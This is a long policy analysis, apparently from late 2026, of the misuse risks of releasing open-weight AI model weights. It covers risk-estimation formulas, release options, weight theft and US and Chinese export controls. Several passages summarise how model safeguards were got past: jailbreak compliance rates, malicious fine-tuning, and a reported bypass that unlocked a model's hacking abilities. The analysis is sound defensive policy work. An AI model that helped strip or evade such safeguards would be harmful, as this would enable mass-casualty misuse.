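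Greenblatt reasons that covid killed around 30 million people and that the release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or pandemics much worse than covid would have to add substantially to the total. He mentions that pandemic deaths vary enormously and that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, but puts no numbers on either. He calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends a lot on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists.

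He nevertheless thinks that people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against releasing models at this level. Public weights let outside researchers study and retrain models, which helps work on AI safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects these benefits to reduce later, larger risks by enough to outweigh the deaths. Open weights are also popular, so opposing them would hurt campaigners politically. He doesn't campaign for release either, because the deaths are a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain.

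Greenblatt's argument works because the later risks he has in mind are so large. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing those expected deaths by only one part in 16,000 would be enough to offset 100,000 deaths a year. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and an increase of the same size would double the expected deaths from the release instead of offsetting them. A commenter on the post objects that safety researchers have hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly work with small ones. If so, much of the benefit would come from less dangerous releases.

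Greenblatt thinks public weights will probably be harmful once models can make AI research progress about one and a half times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He expects much greater danger from biological weapons once models can speed up research on new ones. A system superhuman in nearly all fields could presumably do all of this, so his case for tolerating some releases does not extend to it.

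### How far the estimates agree

The three estimates are all around one percentage point of added risk a year or somewhat less, but they describe different events and are not independent. Righetti used the Forecasting Research Institute's survey as evidence. The eleven people who checked his model had read his draft before giving their own numbers, which may partly explain why their median for the case with AI, 0.6 per cent a year, was close to his 1 per cent.

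The illustrative calculation at the start gives 0.1 successes a year, about ten times GovAI's estimate for the scenario with AI, because it assumes twice as many attempts and about five times the chance of success. The result might be too high for a model that only coaches a novice and too low for a superhuman system that does the work itself.

### Counting downloads, and counting a barrier twice

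Some errors come from poor definitions, such as using a model's download count as A. One sign of this error is that the value of A changes when nobody has gained or lost access.

Treating everyone capable of an attack as an attacker is a similar mistake. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. A good way to catch this mistake is to apply the same method of estimation to the past. The method is wrong if it predicts several biological attacks a year by people who already had the skills.

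Double counting usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose an analyst cuts w to a tenth because most would-be killers lack the patience for a long project, and then includes a 20 per cent chance of being patient enough among the barriers in s. Together these reduce the result fiftyfold, when impatience should reduce it only five- or tenfold. The analyst can also count police work twice. If w comes from a count of completed attacks, it already excludes plots that police stopped, so multiplying by the chance of escaping the police removes them again.

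The rule in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* is to leave out any step whose causes of failure already appear in an earlier one. GovAI applies this rule to patience. Righetti estimates that about 32 per cent of people who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. He already uses these figures to judge how many people would succeed in the laboratory, so he does not multiply by them again.

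Splitting an attack into many steps can also make the estimate too low, even when nothing is counted twice. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give an 11 per cent chance of success, but a real attacker who gets stuck on one might find a way around it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore advises against splitting a step when an expert could judge the whole more reliably. An estimate that gets much smaller each time somebody adds detail probably has this fault.

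### Attackers who copy each other

The formula for the chance of at least one success assumes that attackers act independently, but violence often comes in waves. GovAI cites a rise in jihadist attacks in the West from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, half of them by people inspired by a group they had no connection to.

Suppose attackers copy the same plan, so that the 0.5 successes expected over five years would come in clusters of five. The expected number of clusters is then 0.1, and the chance of any success falls from 39 to about 10 per cent. But a cluster would mean five attacks close together, which could overwhelm hospitals that would have coped with the same attacks spread over several years. If a first success also inspires people who would not otherwise have tried, the expected number of successes rises above 0.5.

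Police can benefit from the same connections. If ten attackers work separately and each has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that police catch all ten is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten share their plans in one online group, where a single informer would expose everyone, that chance could be as high as 50 per cent. Public weights may weaken this advantage, because people who get their plan from a model have less need to talk to each other.

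An estimate probably makes the mistake of treating attacks as independent if it gives only the chance of at least one attack and not how many would come together. Past data can also help detect this. If attacks are independent and their rate is steady, the yearly counts should vary about as much as chance would produce. A run of quiet years followed by a very bad one suggests that the attacks are not independent.

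### Changing the model and nothing else

When a new model makes an attack much easier, the estimate should raise w as well as s, because easier attacks attract more people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) explicitly assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time. This keeps the calculation simple when comparing an AI assistant with and without safeguards, but it's a poor assumption for a release that makes attacks much easier.

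In GovAI's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to about 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one in a million. If both rise, the total exceeds 100,000. Anyone who uses the same w with and without the release should therefore explain why ability would have no effect on motive.

Analysts can also err by applying an old result, such as the laboratory trial's, to a much stronger model. After seeing the results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed did not expect newer models to do much better. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of novices would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. They may be right, but the earlier group of experts expected AI to take at least five years to match the best virologists on a test, and it took months. An estimate ought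 to name the model and date behind each measurement, and analysts ought to revise s before applying the estimate to a later model.

### A single number for a very wide range

A figure like 39 per cent looks much more precise than its inputs. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the initial forecasts were at or below 0.005 per cent and another quarter were at or above 1 per cent. Even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

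Uncertainty also grows with each step towards harm. Righetti's reviewers gave ranges spanning about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the yearly chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. If a published estimate has a narrower range for deaths than for the number of attackers, it probably omits some of the uncertainty.

Using only the middle value can also bias a decision. Suppose w is equally likely to be one in 10 million, one in a million or one in 100,000, with the other inputs as in the first calculation. The expected number of successes over five years is then 0.05, 0.5 or 5, and the average is 1.85, almost four times the middle estimate.

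Outside reviewers can catch some of these errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which a computer security expert checked twelve probabilities, three of which had been secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. But the test used only one reviewer, in a field with many recorded attacks. A biologist checking the chance of an engineered pandemic would have far less to compare it with.

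## Choosing how to release: what a developer can still control

The attempt rate (w) is the most uncertain part of these estimates, and a developer has little influence over it. The developer has more control over access (A), because until the weights are public, it decides who can use the model and can reverse that decision. Its options range from keeping the model private to publishing the weights, and they lower different parts of the estimate.

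### Keeping the model internal

A developer that uses a model only inside the company reduces A to the number of employees with access to it. If 1,000 employees have access, the attempt rate and success chance (s) from the worked estimate give 0.00001 successful attacks a year, a ten-thousandth of the figure for a public release. The developer must also keep the recipe secret.

Keeping a model secret doesn't prevent accidents. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that the main driver was a research model OpenAI used only internally.

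Outsiders lose whatever good they could have done with the model. Defenders also learn less about what attackers may soon be able to do, so they may waste the time they have to prepare. And everyone else has to take the company's word for how capable the model is and what its managers are doing with it.

### Access for vetted users

Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and made it available to selected organisations for defensive security work. If 500 organisations each let 200 people use such a model, A is 100,000, a hundredth of the ten million in the worked estimate, and the expected number of attacks also falls to a hundredth. The attempt rate is probably lower too, because the developer knows who these people are. If they use the model to repair widely used software, s also falls for attackers who use other models.

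Vetting would probably not have excluded Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, because his job gave him a strong case for access. It also fails if a hacker steals an approved user's password. It becomes much weaker if the developer lets approved users download the weights, an option Tse and colleagues list. If each of 500 organisations had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39 per cent.

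Restriction also hurts defenders who are refused access. A government agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through an intermediary, but a small hospital can do none of these. Commey argues that restriction can therefore delay defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is meant to stop. This is a good argument about states and organised crime, but a lone attacker has as few alternatives as the hospital, so vetting holds back the attackers whom public weights would help most.

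Commey suggests that developers approve incident responders in advance for a mode with fewer refusals, limited to one case and logged for later review.

### Structured access

Structured access means letting people use a model through a service that the developer can monitor and withdraw. Most commercial chatbots work this way. With structured access, A includes only the customers who can reliably get around the safeguards. If one in 10,000 of 300 million customers could do so, A would be 30,000. The attempt rate would have to be the rate among those 30,000, which could be higher than among all customers because they may have learned to get around the safeguards in order to misuse the model.

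Monitoring also lowers s. Someone who spends months on a biological attack has to keep asking questions, and the developer can close the account at any point. Monitoring does much less against someone who needs one answer, or whose questions look like ordinary research. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues warn that this can override its safeguards even though the weights never leave the company.

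Customers give up privacy and independence for this protection. A developer that can watch for murderers can also read business secrets, censor political questions, raise prices or withdraw the service without warning. Commey points out that restricted access protects a company's subscription revenue and its hold over its users whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a company's claim to be withholding weights for safety needs some evidence.

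In November 2026 Alibaba presented the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without releasing the weights. This was a large change because people had built more than 151,000 altered versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Ding and Anderson connect the decision with the Chinese government's export proposal, but Alibaba could also gain customers who would otherwise have run the model themselves. Withholding the weights makes A much smaller for the new model but doesn't change it for older Qwen models.

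Researchers have looked for ways to let people run a model themselves without giving them all of it. One way is to keep part of the model on the developer's server and put the rest on the user's machine. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and that the constant communication between the two machines slows the model down. Another way is to distribute the model in encrypted form, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Tying a model to special secure chips might work for a few customers willing to buy them.

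### Releasing a weaker version

A developer can also publish a model that lacks the most dangerous abilities. This leaves A high because anyone can download the weights, but it is meant to lower s.

In November 2026, the Chinese company Tencent released its Hy4 model after reducing its hacking abilities. Moonshot, another Chinese company, took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro around the same time. Ding and Anderson report that these models are weaker at offence and better at defence. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

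A hacker who finds K3.1 Pro unhelpful can still download the original K3 or GLM-5.3. The changes may also be reversible, since someone could try to retrain the model in the missing skills. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, said removing hacking material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". Outside tests of retrained versions would show how much of the missing skill can be restored.

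### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing knowledge after training is difficult, so some researchers try to prevent a model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all of this text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology.

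The strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training data, including a lot of harmless biology. In another version, a small AI model reread the flagged documents for the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back, so that phase lost about 5 per cent of its documents instead of 9. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

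The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. They had to discard many questions because a model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random among the four options. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that did not let them compare the options. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

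Next, the researchers tried to undo the effect of the filtering by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary text did not weaken that effect, but it quickly ruined another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

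Ten thousand steps is still not much. The researchers' attempts each took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle might be collecting good material to train on, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. But only one person has to pay that, and an AI that is good at research could make the material much cheaper to assemble.

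Users can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Combining filtering with the scrambling method prevented this at first, but no defense they tried withstood both retraining and supplied text. They argue that the model adds little for people who can find the right paper, because they could read it themselves. That is a fair point about a small model that repeats facts, but it is less reassuring about a superhuman one, which could explain the paper to a novice, notice the paper's mistakes and plan the work.

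Nobody knows how well the result would hold for a model as large as K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in this experiment. *Deep Ignorance* also tested only factual knowledge, which is one part of what an attacker needs. More encouragingly, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual words and word fragments from the data, instead of whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow. But Casper and colleagues report that the filtering of gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, so the outcome depends heavily on how a developer filters the data.

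Filtering suits biology better than coding. Most people never ask a chatbot about the details of virology, so a model without them loses few customers. Hacking is largely ordinary programming skill used for a bad purpose. A model that can't recognise a security flaw can't repair one either, and removing everything useful to an attacker would leave the developer with a poor programming assistant to sell. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can separate the skills used for attack from those used for defence. If tests confirm that Hy4 and K3.1 Pro are worse at attacking and better at defending, these skills may be easier to separate than this argument implies.

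Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a system that is superhuman in nearly all fields may be self-defeating. Either the system can reconstruct what its developer left out, or the developer has published a different and much less useful model.

### Safeguards added after training

Most developers rely on training a finished model to refuse harmful requests or to forget dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that when outside researchers test such safeguards, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of retraining. The inventors often report that their safeguards withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but one step can use many examples, so the figures are not directly comparable. The few methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Researchers are also trying to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part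 of the model, which the developer could leave out of the release. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at a small scale.

Developers of open-weight models have published little about such work. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and only gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after malicious retraining. None mentioned training designed to resist tampering, or releasing the model in stages. (A developer may have done these things without reporting them.)

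The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers how well these methods work in practice a key gap in the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were public, even with safeguards. A developer estimating s for a release should therefore assume that at least one competent person will remove any safeguards it adds after training.

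### Releasing the weights later

Delaying release keeps A small for a while, but A then rises to what it would have been anyway. The delay has a lasting benefit only if defenders use the time to lower s.

The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has varied widely. Commey counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of its largest version. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its announcement, and the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out the day each model was announced. Eleven days is enough time for a well-run company to install urgent fixes, but not to do much else.

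Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to the company, whose account Tse and colleagues repeat, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people could use it through a service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Ding and Anderson add that Z.AI warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release. This probably prevented some attacks, but it did not make the model hard to misuse, since Anthropic's researchers later got past its safeguards in most of their tests.

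Commey gives a formula for the chance that a head start of T years works, meaning that defenders put protection in place before the release and before sophisticated attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. If defenders finish at a rate of d per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of a per year, the chance is

d / (d + a) × (1 − exp(−(d + a) × T)).

If defenders need about five months on average (d = 2.5) and attackers about a year (a = 0.95), a six-month delay has a 60 per cent chance of working and a one-year delay has a 70 per cent chance. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year delay has an 11 per cent chance, and waiting longer hardly helps. The rates are invented, but the formula shows why the same delay could be valuable against hacking and almost useless against a new disease. Commey therefore recommends tying a release to milestones, such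 as tested fixes, rather than to a date.

If a developer waits, a rival may also publish first and win the users. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around the releases. But a schedule would put some pressure on the evaluators to approve each model by the expected date.

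### Releasing the weights at once

Immediate release lowers neither A nor s. The model's built-in safeguards may lower w slightly by discouraging people who act on impulse and would not look for an altered copy. Even a small obstacle might occasionally matter with a superhuman system that could act on a single sentence. The quality of these safeguards varies a great deal. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's finding that, when testers used common tricks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models it was compared with complied with 8 per cent.

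Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of invented inputs. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards gave the best overall result in 44 per cent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31 per cent, permanent restriction in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. These percentages depend on which inputs he chose, so they are not probabilities. When he widened the input ranges, permanent restriction did best in 32 per cent.

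Permanent restriction was the best policy in under 3 per cent of the combinations with the least misuse by ordinary people, and in 38 per cent of those with the most. Users of the model also have to set a number for how bad an irreversible loss would be. Someone who thinks a release could end civilisation would enter a far larger number than Commey did.

### If someone steals the weights

All the restricted options depend on nobody stealing the model. In a 2024 study, the American research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, such as bribing employees and breaking into the computers that run the model, and set out five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the most determined efforts of the strongest states. RAND judged that no company could reach that level yet, and that doing so would probably take years and help from governments.

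Suppose a thief would post the weights online, and their release would then lead to 0.1 successful attacks a year, as in the worked estimate. If the chance of such a theft is 10 per cent a year, the expected number of attacks over five years is about 0.11, compared with 0.5 if the developer had published the weights at the start. If better security reduces the chance of theft to 1 per cent a year, the expected number is about 0.012. If a developer means to keep a model closed, preventing theft may therefore do more good than any further restriction on customers.

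The size of the weight files gives a little protection against theft. Kimi K3's files total 1,561 GB. If the servers holding them could send out only 1 GB an hour, which is enough for about 250,000 answers of 4,000 characters each, copying the model would take 65 days. An employee who can walk out with a hard drive avoids this limit. A company that serves millions of customers also has to keep copies in several data centres, so structured access gives thieves more targets than an internal model does.

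### When several developers decide separately

Restraint by one developer achieves less if others reach the same ability. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. This doesn't require anyone to be reckless. If ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous release as safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

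1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65 per cent.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member makes the decision, and that member is often mistaken. If one of the ten developers decides never to publish, the chance of a release falls only to 61 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that anyone publishes will be closer to 10 per cent. But the calculation also assumes that everyone wants to avoid a dangerous release. A company that is losing money, or a government that wants to weaken a rival's industry, might publish a model it knows to be risky.

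One remedy is for each developer to follow the group's judgment. If at least six of the ten had to consider a release safe, the chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one would be about one in 7,000, again assuming independent mistakes. Giving each developer a veto would be a bad substitute, because if each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, at least one would block it 65 per cent of the time. Either arrangement would require competitors to share sensitive test results and trust one another. American companies are already asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security.

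Withholding the leading model's weights is useful even if the next developer publishes an equal model six months later, because defenders get six more months to prepare.

### What the public would lose

Withholding weights sacrifices some benefits that have no good substitute. Researchers who want to know how a model works internally have to inspect its parameters, which they can't do through an ordinary chat service. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. A developer could let selected researchers inspect a closed model, but the developer would then decide who could scrutinize it.

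Open weights also make AI cheaper. Any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. In April 2026, models from Chinese developers handled over 45 per cent of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models, and low prices were a large part of the reason.

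The total economic benefit is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI itself, so they rely on comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to countries' economic output in the long run. Most of that software could never help anyone kill thousands of people, so the comparison is more useful for estimating the possible benefits than for judging whether they outweigh the risks.

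A hospital that can't send patients' records to another company may need a model it can run on its own machines, but not necessarily the most capable one. The same is true of many businesses and of people who speak languages that large companies neglect. Publishing a model somewhat below the dangerous level would provide most of the benefit for most of these purposes.

The most serious argument for release is about power. If only a few companies or governments had a system superhuman in nearly all fields, they might be able to outcompete every other business, monitor whole populations or defeat any army. Casper and colleagues accept that closed weights could concentrate a great deal of power. Releasing weaker models would not help much against someone who had the strongest one.

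The risk can be high even when A is small, if w and s are high. Suppose five actors control such a system, each has a 1 per cent chance a year of trying to seize power with it, and one attempt in five would succeed. We would then expect 0.01 successes a year, or about a 5 per cent chance of at least one over five years. These numbers are invented, but far more leaders have tried to make their power permanent than have tried to kill as many people as possible, and the system's owners would start with money, computing power and perhaps an army.

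Making the weights public would only partly guard against a takeover by a few. Everyone would have the same model, but a company with a million chips could run far more copies than its critics could, and it might already have a better, unreleased model. Commey points out that a release can narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while increasing the total capacity for harm. People worried about a takeover could instead demand outside inspectors, several competing suppliers, and rules that prevent any single executive from giving the system secret orders. These measures would lower the owners' w and s without giving everyone else the weights.

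Keeping the weights private would also leave room to correct a mistake. If the inspectors turned out to be powerless, or the danger from individuals smaller than expected, the developer could still publish the weights. However, the people deciding would be those who benefit most from keeping the weights private, so someone else would need the power to overrule them.

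## Legal controls on release, and what can be done afterwards

Governments can overrule a developer in either direction, but so far they have mostly tried to stop models from spreading. In December 2026, neither the United States, China nor the European Union had a published law that made developers prove a model safe before releasing its weights. They had a patchwork of narrower controls and proposals:

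| Control | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export directive on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Partly lifted | Anthropic | While the company hosts the models |
| American framework under Executive Order 14409 | Text still unpublished in mid-October | Unclear | Before general release |
| American ban on Chinese open-weight models | Under discussion | American companies, perhaps individuals | After publication |
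| Chinese export licences for leading models | Proposed | Chinese exporters | Before the weights leave China |
| Chinese export registration | In force since 16 October | Chinese exporters | Before the weights leave China |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers that offer models in the EU | Before and after release |
| American rule on remote access to chips | In force since November | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | Before a customer gets the computing power |

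### From monitoring to an off switch

American policy on open weights began with monitoring. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict them yet because it saw too little evidence of marginal risk. It recommended that officials collect more evidence and prepare to act on it. This can work if dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, because officials then have some time to act before open-weight models catch up.

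In January 2025 the Biden administration required export licences for some of the most advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models with public weights. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could therefore have published them online without a licence. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026.

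State laws add duties for developers but give states no power to block a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the largest Chinese training runs as of 20 October had used only about a fifth of that, so the law did not cover the developers of the leading open-weight models.

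The Commerce Department went much further on 12 June 2026. In an unpublished letter, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, released days earlier. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards that gave users the models' full hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

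A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. The government had never treated access to a hosted model as an export, and nobody has tested in court whether this is legal.

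The directive cut A for Fable 5 to almost nothing within a day, which was possible because Anthropic still held the weights. The same directive sent to Moonshot a day after it released Kimi K3's weights would have left every copy working. The directive also bound only one company, and its legal terms covered only foreigners. Americans, including any who were planning a massacre, lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Just Security similarly objects that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home.

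There was political damage as well. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Every such episode gives other countries a reason to prefer weights they can download and keep.

Executive Order 14409, also from June, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with the government before releasing advanced models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system. When he wrote in mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. A voluntary system depends on developers wanting the government's goodwill. It has no obvious way to influence a foreign company or an anonymous group that trains a model and posts the weights. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should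 still have to reduce foreseeable risks. If the framework excluded open models, it would not cover the releases that nobody can reverse.

### Banning Chinese models in America

American officials have also discussed keeping Chinese open-weight models out of the country. Their main complaint is that Chinese companies distilled the models from American ones without permission, so preventing mass murder is at most a secondary aim. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table", and that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any of the developers on its trade blacklist over distillation and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public agencies buy. A month later,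 *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cited a source at a Chinese laboratory who thought Congress might make it illegal to download and deploy the models.

Amodei objects that the attackers he worries about are not legitimate firms, so a rule for legitimate firms would not stop them. Suppose, for example, that ten million people run a Chinese model without safeguards, and ten of them try to cause mass harm each year. If nine in ten of the others obey a ban and all ten attackers ignore it, the number of users (A) falls to about a million, but the share who attempt mass harm (w) rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. There are still ten attempts a year, because the ban removed only people who would not have attacked anyone.

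A ban might still hinder attackers indirectly. American hosts would stop offering the models, so someone who can't set up a server would have to find a host abroad. Chinese developers would lose customers and might publish less. But a hacker outside the United States would hardly be affected, and American companies that use the models because they are cheap would lose them at once.

### Whether weights are speech

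An American law against publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

The closest precedent is encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the question stayed open. Programmers read source code to learn from it and discuss it. Some researchers study model weights and publish what they find, but nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads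 code, and most people download weights to make a computer do something. Governments have more freedom to regulate what machines do than what people say. A narrow law against releasing models with a dangerous ability shown in tests therefore seems more likely to survive a court challenge than a law against releasing large models in general.

American courts have also set conditions for licensing speech. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court ruled that the censor must decide quickly and prove its case, and that a judge must review the decision promptly. A licensing system for weights could meet all these conditions. If a judge took two months to decide, a harmless model would come out two months late, which is a small harm compared with permanently publishing a dangerous one. The letter to Anthropic had none of these protections.

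Court cases can also come too late. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, because there was no longer a secret to protect. A case to stop the release of an AI model's weights would end the same way if a single copy leaked.

### China's Announcement 48

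China has proposed something closer to a licensing law. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which would add 23 AI technologies to a list of exports that are forbidden or need a licence. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of these conditions:

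- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten, for example in overall performance, a specialised ability or amount of use.

The first condition currently covers no Chinese model. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per token for each of them. A model like K3 would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, far more text than developers are known to use. The second condition covers K3 because it counts all 2.8 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models above two trillion, and notes that a developer could design its next model to stay just under the limit.

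The top-ten condition is the broadest, and the draft does not name the ranking that officials would use. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rank that counts is the one at the time of export. A model that is eighth in the world this year may be twentieth next year, and its developer could then export it freely unless it met one of the other conditions. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, but a model that can help someone start a pandemic can still do so after better models have come out.

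The draft exempts anything already public, including K3 and a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that Alibaba released the Qwen model's weights in August. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final.

Even new open-weight models would be easy to license. China's commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, more or less on filing, in an explanation reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Customers abroad could use a restricted model through its developer's service without a licence. A company that installed the model on servers abroad would need one, though the process would be easier if it owned the servers.

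Under these rules, publishing the weights might be easier to get approved than giving them to one foreign cloud company, even though publication creates a greater risk of misuse. The company would be a single additional host and could monitor its customers, whereas anyone could host published weights. The ministry has not released all the details of automatic licensing, so the final rules could be stricter.

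Other entries in the draft would forbid exporting AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and would require licences for some AI that finds software flaws. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry said one reason was that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire such tools, which is very close to the concern about public weights. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, suggests that a system's classification may depend partly on whether it is mainly meant for sensitive uses, so a general model that is also good at hacking might not be covered.

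Only the registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology. A week later, ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relayed a state broadcaster's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases, so the requirement doesn't block publication. Public consultation on the rest closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

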